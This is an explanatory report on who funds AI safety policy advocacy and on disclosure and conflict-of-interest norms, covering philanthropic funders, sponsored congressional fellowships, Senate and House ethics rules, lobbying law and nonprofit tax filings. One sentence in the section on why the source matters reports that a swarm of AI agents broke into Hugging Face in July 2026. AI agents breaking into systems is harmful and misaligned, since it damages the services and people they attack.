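# Funding disclosure and conflict-of-interest norms in AI safety policy advocacy

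## What is a conflict of interest, and who pays for AI safety policy work?

AI safety policy advocacy is the effort to persuade governments to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence, which range from criminal misuse to the loss of human control over very capable systems. The people who do this work draft bills, brief legislators, test AI models and run public campaigns. Hardly any of them sell a product, so they depend on outside funding. A few philanthropies have supplied most of the money so far. A growing share comes from people who became rich at the developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Companies and investors that want lighter regulation pay for advocacy of their own.

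Disclosure and conflict-of-interest norms govern what these groups tell their audiences about their funding, and when they decline it or recuse themselves because of it. The law imposes some of these norms, and each group chooses the rest. Those choices differ considerably.

### Conflict, appearance and bias

Conflicts of interest have been debated in medicine for much longer than in AI policy. In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine defined a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement about a primary interest (National Academies, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*).

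The primary interest is the duty that comes with the job. For a doctor it is the patient's welfare, and for a policy analyst it is roughly an accurate account of what a law would do. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most are legitimate and become a problem only when they outweigh the duty. Rules concentrate on money because people can count and compare it, but the committee noted that money is not necessarily more corrupting than the other interests. In a field as small as AI safety, funders and grantees often share friends and convictions, which rules about money don't cover.

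The definition also needs some adjustment for advocacy. A campaign group that openly argues one side promises its audience less impartiality than a think tank that offers neutral analysis, so the same donation creates a worse conflict at the think tank.

The committee held that a conflict of interest exists as soon as there is a risk that someone's judgement will be compromised. It found the common contrast between "actual" and "apparent" or "perceived" conflicts confusing, because the contrast suggests that nothing is wrong until someone's judgement has been compromised. Compromised judgement is bias, which calls for different remedies, such as a misconduct inquiry. Analysts can therefore write fair or biased papers whether or not they have a conflict of interest. The committee also feared that a loose category of "appearances" would let any uninformed suspicion count as a charge, and it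 wanted charges to be based on past experience and relevant facts.

Some professionals still take the phrase "conflict of interest" as an accusation. Thomas Stossel, a physician quoted by the National Academies, called disclosure policies in medical education "deeply disrespectful of physicians and researchers". The National Academies committee answered that people who use the term are describing a situation, not judging the person in it.

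### Four responses, on one invented case

Suppose an analyst at a think tank is writing a paper on a bill that would require developers to pay outside firms for safety tests. The think tank's largest donor founded one of those firms, and the analyst owns a few shares in it from an earlier job. These ties create a conflict of interest, even though nobody has asked the analyst to favour the bill and there may be excellent reasons to favour it.

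The National Academies assess how serious a conflict of interest is by asking how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could cause. The likelihood depends on the size of the interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. A donor who has covered a third of an organization's budget for five years is a greater concern than one who once paid for a conference. The potential harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent checks the work. A bill that binds a whole industry would affect many people, while a tough outside review of a policy paper would lower the risk.

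The think tank has four responses open to it, and they run from weak to strong.

- **Disclosure** means telling the audience about the tie without removing it. The paper's first page names the donor, the size of the grant and the analyst's shares. Readers can then discount the argument as they see fit, but both interests remain in place.
- **Recusal** means staying out of the decision. The analyst hands the paper to a colleague who owns no shares. This deals with the shares and leaves the donor, who pays part of the colleague's salary too. To recuse itself as an institution, the think tank would have to leave the bill alone.
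- **Divestment** means giving up the financial interest. The analyst sells the shares, and the think tank ends the grant and returns what it has not spent. The paper can go ahead, though some gratitude may linger, along with the hope of a later grant.
- **Refusal** comes earliest. The think tank declines the donor's money in the first place, and the donor never becomes a source of conflict. It pays for this with a smaller budget, and perhaps with no paper.

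Stronger responses tend to have greater drawbacks, so the committee did not recommend the strongest response in every case. It called for proportionate responses, under which a relationship may continue if its benefits outweigh the risks that remain after safeguards. It considered disclosure usually necessary, but insufficient on its own.

### The legal forms

The donor in this case could support the bill through several kinds of organisation, which US law treats differently. The think tank is probably a 501(c)(3), a charity that may lobby only within limits, may not take part in election campaigns, and need not publish most donors' names. A 501(c)(4) is an advocacy nonprofit that may lobby freely and do some election work, usually without naming its donors. A super PAC is a political committee that must name its donors but may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it acts independently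 of candidates. A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor recommends grants from it, and they can appear under the charity's name alone.

So the founder of the testing firm could support the think tank through a donor-advised fund, pay a 501(c)(4) to advertise for the bill, and back friendly candidates through a super PAC. Of the three, only the super PAC would have to publish the founder's name. If the 501(c)(4) passed the founder's money to the super PAC, the super PAC's public filing would list the 501(c)(4) instead of the founder. "Dark money" is the common name for political spending whose original donors are not public.

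### Coefficient Giving

The field was tiny until recently. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*. The guide's best guess of total philanthropic funding for AI safety through mid-2026 is under $5 billion. It opens by disclosing that the field's largest funder is also 80,000 Hours' primary funder.

That largest funder is Coefficient Giving. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook. It became independent in June 2017 as Open Philanthropy (GiveWell, 2017) and announced its current name in November 2025 as part of a move towards serving many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of the money still comes from Good Ventures. *2025 Letter from the CEO*, by chief executive Berger (2026), reports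 that Coefficient directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from other donors. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Good Ventures has no staff and works closely with Coefficient, whose staff do the research behind the grants.

AI is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving funds. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put its commitments to GiveWell-recommended global health programmes at $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028. But its AI budget has grown very fast. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and more than $1 billion expected for 2026, with $352 million in August 2026 alone. Outside tallies of its public grants come to about $400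 million for 2025. The two AI counts differ in scope. Coefficient describes its total as covering technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", and does not mention policy grants. None of these totals separates policy work from laboratory research, so they all overstate what reaches groups that advise governments.

Coefficient's influence also extends beyond its own grants. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads part of its AI work, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that it was advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give.

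The recipients include most kinds of group that a legislator is likely to meet. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists think tanks (RAND, the Center for New American Security, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology), the data group Epoch AI, the technical laboratory Redwood Research, and training programmes such as MATS and BlueDot Impact. Coefficient Giving has also supported policy fellows, specialists who work in a government office while an outside body often pays their salary, as in the Horizon fellowship.

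The same essay acknowledges that Coefficient and Good Ventures hold "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asks others to correct the two funders' blind spots. It argues for more donors partly because a policy group's funders affect how its audience receives it, whereas bed nets work equally well whoever funds them. A conservative group therefore gains credibility from visibly conservative donors, as does a group working on European law from European donors. Many grantees also want less than half of their budget to come from any single source. Some conservative groups may not suit Good Ventures at all, according to the essay, and must find money elsewhere.

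Critics draw a harsher conclusion from the same concentration of funding. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, argued that public distrust of AI is manufactured. Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces much of the money behind hundreds of pro-regulation groups to a small circle of donors in effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where evidence suggests they will do the most good. Weiss-Blatt names Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, who was convicted of fraud. The funder and its critics agree that the money comes from few donors but disagree about whether that makes the concern about AI less sincere or less correct, which can't be determined from a list of donors.

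### The other funders

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people who seek or give grants, estimates the main philanthropic flows. Many of its figures are best guesses from public information, and it counts some money twice when one funder gives to another.

| Funder | Source of the money | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400m | $1bn | Think tanks, technical research, evaluators, training |
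| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60m | $350m | Grants that it recommends to those donors, and its own funds |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, effects on young people |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests | $30m | $100m | Preventing misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
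| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35m | $30m | Efforts to restrict AI, and safer uses of it |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m | Academic research |

When the digest's smaller funds are counted too, Coefficient accounts for nearly three quarters of the 2025 money and a little over half of what the digest expects for 2026. Its share is falling even though its spending more than doubles, because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are growing faster. Longview, one of these newcomers, had help from Coefficient with its running costs in its early years.

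Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a smaller donor with unusually explicit policy aims. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists certificates for data centres, speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches among his priorities. He also led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021, according to the Substack essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, so he funds advocacy on AI regulation while investing in a company it would bind. Other donors may have a similar stake. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, who founded the grant platform Manifund, guesses that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes both depend heavily on AI. Coefficient has AI investments of its own and has promised future equity from them to a malaria charity, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient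 still has a reason to want those investments to do well, even though equity that pays for bed nets enriches nobody there.

Some smaller grants fund policy work directly. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a joint call with Macroscopic, offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer.

AI developers also fund this work. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for the company's own software. Much larger sums go into politics. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation, according to *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* in Transformer, a news site whose primary funder is Coefficient. Leading the Future, a super PAC set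 up to discourage AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found that by October 2026 the group had reported no new donations for a quarter, while super PACs that favour safety had become a major source of election money. Private gifts from AI staff may soon exceed all these sums, since Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

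Governments mostly pay for their own experts. The United States, Britain and several other countries run AI safety institutes, but Berger said in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that these have struggled to keep staff. Berger sees a role for philanthropy in building expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and expects regulators to hire some of those people later. If they do, the question of who funded these experts will also apply to government staff.

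### Why the source matters

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where programmers share models and code. OpenAI brought in two main outside groups to analyse the breach. Smith reports that one of them, Redwood Research, had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. Few legislative offices have the access, staff and technical training to reproduce Redwood's analysis, or to check an industry group's claim that a proposed safety test would be unworkable, so legislators judge the people making the claims instead.

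Experts often object that others should look at the work and ignore the money. The National Academies reply that most people affected by a decision cannot assess the work, and that those who can may do so only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls with respectable reasons on each side, so acceptance may depend on whether the audience trusts the expert's motives. Even sound findings can fail to persuade when a secondary interest is prominent. This reply is especially strong in AI policy, where much of the argument concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so no result can prove the expert right in time.

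Concentrated funding makes the legislator's position harder. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, an essay on effective altruism's own forum, calls a single dominant funder "a single point of failure" and recalls the damage done when Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation collapsed. Groups that had nothing to do with a funder's mistakes can lose both their money and their standing. A legislator who cannot check a claim will usually ask for a second opinion, but in AI safety the second expert may well have the same funder as the first. Even if both are right, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had different funders.

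## What happened when outside money paid for AI staff in Congress?

A legislator who cannot check an expert's claims can try to add an expert to their staff. Few congressional offices can afford someone who knows AI well, so outside organisations have offered to pay the salary. The office gets skilled help for free, but someone paid by an outside organisation may then draft its bills.

### How the Horizon fellowship works

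The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, runs the programme that has drawn the most criticism. It recruits people who know AI, biotechnology or similar fields, trains them, and pays them while they work full time in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the terms for 2027. Horizon selects fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. After about three months of part-time training, fellows approach the offices that interest them, with introductions and interview practice from Horizon, and the offices make offers. Horizon pays fellows a base salary of $130,000, or at least $190,000 if they are senior fellows. The host supervises and directs all their work. Most placements last a year, and some fellows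 stay for a second.

Horizon therefore decides who enters the pool, and the congressional office decides what work they do. Horizon's defenders tend to stress the office's control over the work, while its critics tend to stress Horizon's control over who gets into the pool.

By July 2026 the programme had more than 100 fellows and alumni. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* gives a higher figure of 150, taken from Horizon's own review of 2025, which covers everyone that any Horizon programme had helped enter technology policy. Only a minority of fellows went to Congress. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones.

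The first money came from Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, described how the project began in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He had no charity of his own, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate the project. It put almost $3 million into the 2022 class and later gave grants to launch Horizon as a separate organization. Zwetsloot said he ran the project independently throughout, and that Horizon turns down donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes.

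Horizon has since found other donors, though the public can't identify all of them. Tax filings gathered in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Coefficient's money, gave $11.8 million. The next two largest funders, National Philanthropic Trust and Silicon Valley Community Foundation, together gave $14 million. Both sponsor donor-advised funds, so the people who gave nearly half of the recorded money may not be named in any public filing.

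### What Politico reported in October 2023

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, worked on AI legislation mainly with three senators, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed that companies should need a licence to build advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows had worked at the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and three federal departments.

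Much of this was already online. Horizon's website listed placements and gave the Blumenthal fellow's previous job. Open Philanthropy had written on its site that fellows would take part in "drafting legislation". Politico connected these facts and asked about the rest, with limited success. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, would not say how much it had spent on the fellows since the first grant. Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan.

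Politico also found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy offered to consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". That phrase had since been removed from Horizon's page about the fellowship. In the same document, Open Philanthropy said it valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said they did not screen for beliefs about long-term AI risk.

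Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected to the arrangement itself. He argued that a congressional fellow should not work on any issue in which the funder has specific policy interests, and should not draft bills or brief members on subjects where the funder might benefit. He described the case as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suspected an attempt to hide where the fellows came from and called for full disclosure.

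Stretton's phrase fits poorly because Horizon's main backer was a philanthropy, though one with close ties to AI developers. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts with this funding would promote licensing and so entrench the leading companies. But OpenAI's chief executive had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while an Anthropic co-founder had publicly opposed it, so it is hard to see how a fellow could have served both companies on this issue.

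Levine called the idea that money motivated the funder or its grantees "misguided", and Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic shares into philanthropy. These statements answer the charge of greed but don't address the funder's convictions, which are also a secondary interest. Open Philanthropy did not hide that it wanted policies against catastrophic AI risk. Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals or direct fellows to particular offices.

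The offices mostly answered that their members were in charge. Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator decides policy and that senior aides always supervise the fellow. Blumenthal's spokesperson said the senator makes his own decisions. The House Science Committee's spokesperson said its fellow worked under policy staff. Young's office said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology and had little to do with AI policy. Rounds's office did not reply.

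### Fellows on technology companies' money

Two months later Politico asked the same questions about industry funding. Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, reported on six AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had just placed in the Senate. AAAS has sent scientists to Congress for some fifty years, mostly with money from government, foundations and nonprofits, but Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 per cent of this group's funding.

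The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive and also advised OpenAI. He proposed it to the head of AAAS over dinner in July 2023, wrote to friends who ran technology companies, and contributed a little of his own money. By October the fellows were working for Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy, Mark Kelly and the Senate Banking Committee. Mundie said he had acted on his own initiative. AAAS said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where fellows were placed.

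Heinrich and Rounds thus had one AI fellow paid with Open Philanthropy's money and another paid with the industry's. Horizon also gave AAAS $150,000 to help start the new programme, so the two sources of funding were partly mixed.

Stretton objected to the companies' funding on the same grounds, saying that most people would worry if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee. Like Open Philanthropy, the companies said in their defence that they had not picked the fellows. On the facts Bordelon reports, the industry's role looks at least as troubling as Open Philanthropy's, because the five companies would have had to obey the laws under discussion and a man who advised two of them designed the programme.

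The most openly disclosed sponsorship drew the harshest criticism. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had two technology fellows in House offices and announced them as "presented by" Google and Facebook. Zach Graves, who ran a right-of-centre think tank that has itself hosted Horizon fellows, thought the arrangement was probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical.

### What the ethics rules require

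Both chambers generally ban private money for official work. In 1977 a House commission considered whether a company or a businessman could properly pay for the House's official business, and concluded that a "wall" should separate official from unofficial funds, according to a letter reprinted in the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022). Fellowships are exempt if they mainly benefit the fellow's education and give special interests no undue advantage.

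The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* describes a similar exception for the Senate. The supervising senator judges whether a programme is mainly educational. "Mainly educational" is a generous description of many AI fellowships, because their defenders usually justify them by what Congress, rather than the fellow, learns.

| | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden work | Issues related to the interest of the company, person or industry that provides most of the money | Duties that benefit the sponsor directly or indirectly, beyond the fellow's own learning |
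| Report on who pays, and how much | At the start, every quarter and at the end | None |
| Who signs it | The supervising senator or officer, and the fellow | Nobody, though the sponsor should be willing to confirm its role in writing |
| Public access | Yes, through the Office of Public Records | None |
| Promise to follow the code of conduct | In writing, for full-time work of more than 90 days | The committee recommends a promise of creditable conduct |

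The Senate Ethics Committee's two-page *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025) has fields for the fellow's name, office, hours and pay, and for the name and address of the "sponsoring service or organization", but none for the sponsor's own donors. A report on a Horizon fellow can therefore name Horizon without naming Horizon's donors.

Senate fellows must also disclose their personal finances if they serve more than 60 days and earn above a threshold, which was $150,160 in 2025. Horizon's new senior fellows would earn more than that, but an ordinary fellow's base salary would not exceed it. A fellow who came from an AI developer and still held its shares could earn above or below the threshold.

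In the House, the only check on staff paid by outsiders is the office that benefits from their free help. The House Ethics Committee gives the example of a scientist whose employer, a drug company, pays her salary while she works for the Science Committee. She may do this if she avoids working on legislation that directly benefits the company. But the Ethics Committee concedes that it cannot technically enforce House rules against people who are not House employees.

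How far these rules restrict an AI fellow depends on the words "primarily" and "interest". The Senate restriction covers fellows whose money comes primarily from a single company, individual or industry. The programme that got 35 per cent of its money from five technology companies is well short of that. Horizon's first cohort looks more exposed, because nearly all its money came from one philanthropic couple. If "interest" means a financial stake, a foundation that worries about AI catastrophe may have none. If it includes policy aims, as Stretton believes, a fellow funded by that foundation could do almost no work on AI legislation. Elsewhere in the same guidance, the committee drops "primarily" and bars work on the interests of whichever outside entity funds the programme. Horizon could answer that it is the entity, and that it takes no policy positions. Both programmes easily avoid the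 rule unless someone traces the money through the intermediary to the original donor.

The Senate has also enforced its rules weakly. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* examined 442 reports that Senate offices filed between April 2016 and July 2018. About 14 per cent did not name the source of the money. POGO also compared AAAS's alumni directory with the files for 2008 to 2018 and found both required forms for only 30 per cent of 230 Senate placements. People could read the forms only in person. These figures predate the AI fellowships, and compliance may have improved since.

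POGO's cases suggest that the ban on related work was no firmer. The American Nuclear Society paid Benjamin Reinke $60,000 for a year in which he worked on an energy bill for a Senate committee. The society endorsed the bill after the Senate added a nuclear amendment. It told POGO that it kept an "arms-length relationship" with its fellows and followed the rules. POGO's earlier investigation, *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, described a fellow in Senator Lamar Alexander's office whose $168,000 salary came from the contractor that runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Alexander was then leading a successful effort to exempt such laboratories from a law on information technology spending. POGO could not show that either fellow had changed legislation for a sponsor.

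POGO sponsors its own congressional fellows, so it has had to follow the standard it sets. It publishes each fellow's stipend and host office, makes fellows agree to avoid work that benefits POGO, and limits its contact with them to employment matters. A watchdog can do this fairly easily because Congress deals with many subjects besides government oversight, but an AI programme that followed the same practice would have to keep its fellows away from the subject they came to work on.

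### Would Congress manage without them?

Supporters of the fellowships point out that Congress knows little about technology. Travis Moore, a former House aide, told Bordelon that he once handled a cybersecurity bill he did not understand. Nobody in Congress could answer his questions, so he went to a large technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". He later founded TechCongress, another fellowship programme. A sponsored fellow often takes the place of a lobbyist, who has a plainer and stronger interest in the bill. Max Moran (2026) writes in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that six of the largest technology companies now employ two lobbyists for every three members of Congress.

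This is a good argument for having experts in Congress, but a weaker one for having a funder with views on AI law pay for them. TechCongress began with money from a LinkedIn founder, but by 2023 it refused corporate donations and relied on general foundations such as Knight and Ford. It also saw an applicant's wish to work only on AI as a warning sign. In 2026 it placed 15 fellows in congressional offices to advise on AI and other subjects, from data privacy to energy (TechCongress, *Where They're Serving*). Still, it isn't wholly separate from the other programmes. Tax data in Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show that Horizon gave TechCongress's foundation a total of $240,000.

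The offices' main defence is that senior staff supervise the fellow, but this supervision is weakest on AI itself, because an office takes on an AI specialist when nobody else there knows the subject. Senior aides can reject a proposal that clashes with the member's politics, but they may well miss an option that the fellow never mentioned. A funder could therefore influence an office without giving any instructions, if the programme attracted people who already shared the funder's worries.

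It is uncertain whether Horizon's selection has had that effect. The Washington Examiner pointed to fellows who worked on export controls for advanced chips, a policy that many effective altruists favour. One supported them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted another, introduced a bill to give American chip buyers priority over foreign ones, and his office did not say whether the fellow had helped with it. But many national security conservatives want the same controls for their own reasons, so Banks may have needed no persuading. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows' opinions vary widely, and some have published essays against heavy AI regulation. Neither the Examiner nor Politico reported a fellow altering a bill at a funder's request.

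Fellowships also leave Congress with the same gap a year later. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, complained to Bordelon that fellows leave before an institution can learn much from them. Moore said that two thirds of his fellows wanted to stay in Congress but under a third could. When one does stay, as Horizon's fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee did, Congress takes over the salary and the quarterly reports stop, even though the outside funder has helped to choose a permanent member of staff.

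### Experts on the public payroll

Nearly everyone in this dispute would prefer Congress to pay for its own experts. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that government needs permanent in-house capacity. An aide to Wyden, whose office had an AAAS fellow, said that more money for staff would reduce the need for fellowships. Fifteen specialists on Horizon's standard base salary would cost about $2 million a year before benefits, a small sum by federal standards.

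From 1974 until a new Republican majority closed it in 1995, Congress's nonpartisan Office of Technology Assessment advised members on subjects from acid rain to lie detectors. Max Moran, writing for a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, wants Congress to rebuild it. The closure shows a weakness in his proposal, since Congress can abolish an office of publicly funded experts when it dislikes their advice. The AI Talent Act, which Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced in *Reps. Jacobs, Obernolte, Fallon, Brown and Sens. Kim, Husted Lead Bipartisan and Bicameral Bill* (2025), would help federal agencies recruit specialists but does not address Congress's own staff.

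Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, reported that Moran, a Texas Republican, was recruiting a fellow to work solely on AI in his personal office from January 2027. No other representative appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Moran has sponsored a bill that would require AI developers to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, so the fellow will probably work on rules for those developers.

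Irwin does not report who will pay the fellow. Direct recruitment to a member's personal staff suggests the House will, which would make the recruit an ordinary employee under enforceable rules. But the House manual uses the word "fellow" for someone whose salary comes from an outside sponsor. In that case, Moran could not raise the money himself, and nobody would have to publish the sponsor's name. He is unusually well placed to change that because he sits on the House Ethics Committee.

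Most AI experts already on the public payroll work for committees, where the majority party does most of the hiring. Democrats take over the majority in January (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*) and will fill most of those posts.

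## What must lobbyists and advocacy groups reveal by law?

A senator who takes on a sponsored fellow must at least file a public report that names the sponsor. Groups that try to influence Congress from outside follow other rules, which Congress wrote at different times for lobbyists, nonprofits, election spenders, hearing witnesses and foreign agents. An AI policy group can come under several of these rules or none.

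### Lobbyists

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbying firms, and organisations with lobbyists on their staff, to register with Congress and report every quarter. The official *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), from the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20 per cent of their time for a client on lobbying over any three-month period. A contact is a conversation, letter or email with a member of Congress, a congressional aide or a senior executive official about policy. Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds* (2025), a factsheet for nonprofits, lists bills, federal rules, executive orders and the running of federal programmes among the subjects that count. Research and planning also count towards the 20 per cent if the person meant them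 for use in such contacts.

An organisation with a lobbyist on staff need not register if it spends no more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbying firm need not register for any client that pays it no more than $3,500. Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025) calls these sums low and the test for being a lobbyist relatively high, so the 20 per cent rule probably keeps more groups off the register than these thresholds do. The handbook describes a law firm with two lawyers who work for the same client. One spends 15 per cent of her time on lobbying and talks to officials, while the other spends 25 per cent but talks to none. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm need not register, even if the client pays it more than $3,500.

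Registered groups must report their lobbying within 20 days after each quarter ends. They name their lobbyists, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and the specific issues they lobbied on; a bill number alone is not enough. They also report their lobbying income or spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000. A reader can learn that a developer paid four people to lobby the Senate on one section of an AI bill, but not which senators they met. Twice a year, registered groups and their lobbyists also report their political donations.

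The reports contain much less about where the money came from. An organisation that employs its own lobbyists is listed as its own client, so the public can see who paid when the client is Google, but not when it is a nonprofit funded by others. The organisation must name an outside backer in its registration only if the backer gives more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the lobbying and also "actively participates" in planning, supervising or controlling that work. According to the handbook, "merely donating or paying dues" is passive.

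The handbook's examples show how much a backer can do and still count as passive. In one, an association has 100 members that each pay $30,000 a month towards its lobbying. It need not name a member that attends the annual meeting, passes on its own list of legislative priorities and answers the lobbyists' occasional questions. In another, ten organisations each put $50,000 into a coalition, which must name the one with a vice president who helps to direct the strategy. So a developer that pays dues to a trade association can stay off the register as easily as a philanthropist who funds a safety group.

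The rules are stricter for foreign backers. The registration must name a foreign entity that finances the client "in whole or major part", even if that entity has no say in the strategy. It would have to name a Swiss foundation that paid most of a lobbying group's budget, but might not have to name an American foundation that paid all of it.

The totals can also leave out spending on "grassroots" campaigns, such as advertisements that urge people to contact their representatives, because the Act's definition of lobbying excludes them. Charities and many companies may instead report the figure they calculate for tax purposes, which includes spending on grassroots campaigns and on lobbying state governments. Two groups that run the same campaign can therefore report very different sums.

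Registered lobbyists appear to comply well with the disclosure rules. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the latest annual audit by Congress's auditors, sampled 101 quarterly reports. Lobbyists could document the income or spending in an estimated 94 per cent of reports, though about 22 per cent may have left out a lobbyist's earlier government job. But the law does not require the auditors to look for groups that should have registered but didn't.

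Enforcement is mild, although fines can reach $200,000 and a corrupt violation can bring five years in prison. The US Attorney's Office in Washington, which enforces the Act, had received 12,391 referrals about missing reports for 2016 to 2025. By December 2025, lobbyists had filed the missing reports in 46 per cent of those cases. The office did not tell GAO of any civil or criminal action against a lobbyist in 2025.

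### Nonprofit tax returns

Tax law requires disclosure even from groups that never lobby. According to the IRS's *Many tax-exempt organizations have until May 15 to file information returns*, nonprofits with annual receipts above $50,000 generally file a Form 990 or its shorter version, which anyone may inspect. They list large donors on an attachment called Schedule B, and the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) set out who may see the donors' names.

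| Type of organisation | Does the tax authority receive donors' names? | Does the public see them? |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Yes | Yes |
| Political organisation under section 527 | Yes | Yes |
| Other 501(c)(3) charity, such as most think tanks | Yes | No |
| 501(c)(4) advocacy group | Only on request | No |

A 501(c)(4) writes "N/A" in place of a donor's name on its IRS filing and keeps the name in its own records. Donation amounts are public for every type of nonprofit, so a reader may learn that a think tank's largest donor gave $4 million but nothing else about that donor.

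Some large gifts do not appear on the schedule. The usual threshold is $5,000, but a charity with broad public support lists only donors who gave more than 2 per cent of its contributions for the year, if that amount is higher than $5,000. The cut-off is $14,000 for a charity that raised $700,000 and $1.2 million for one that raised $60 million.

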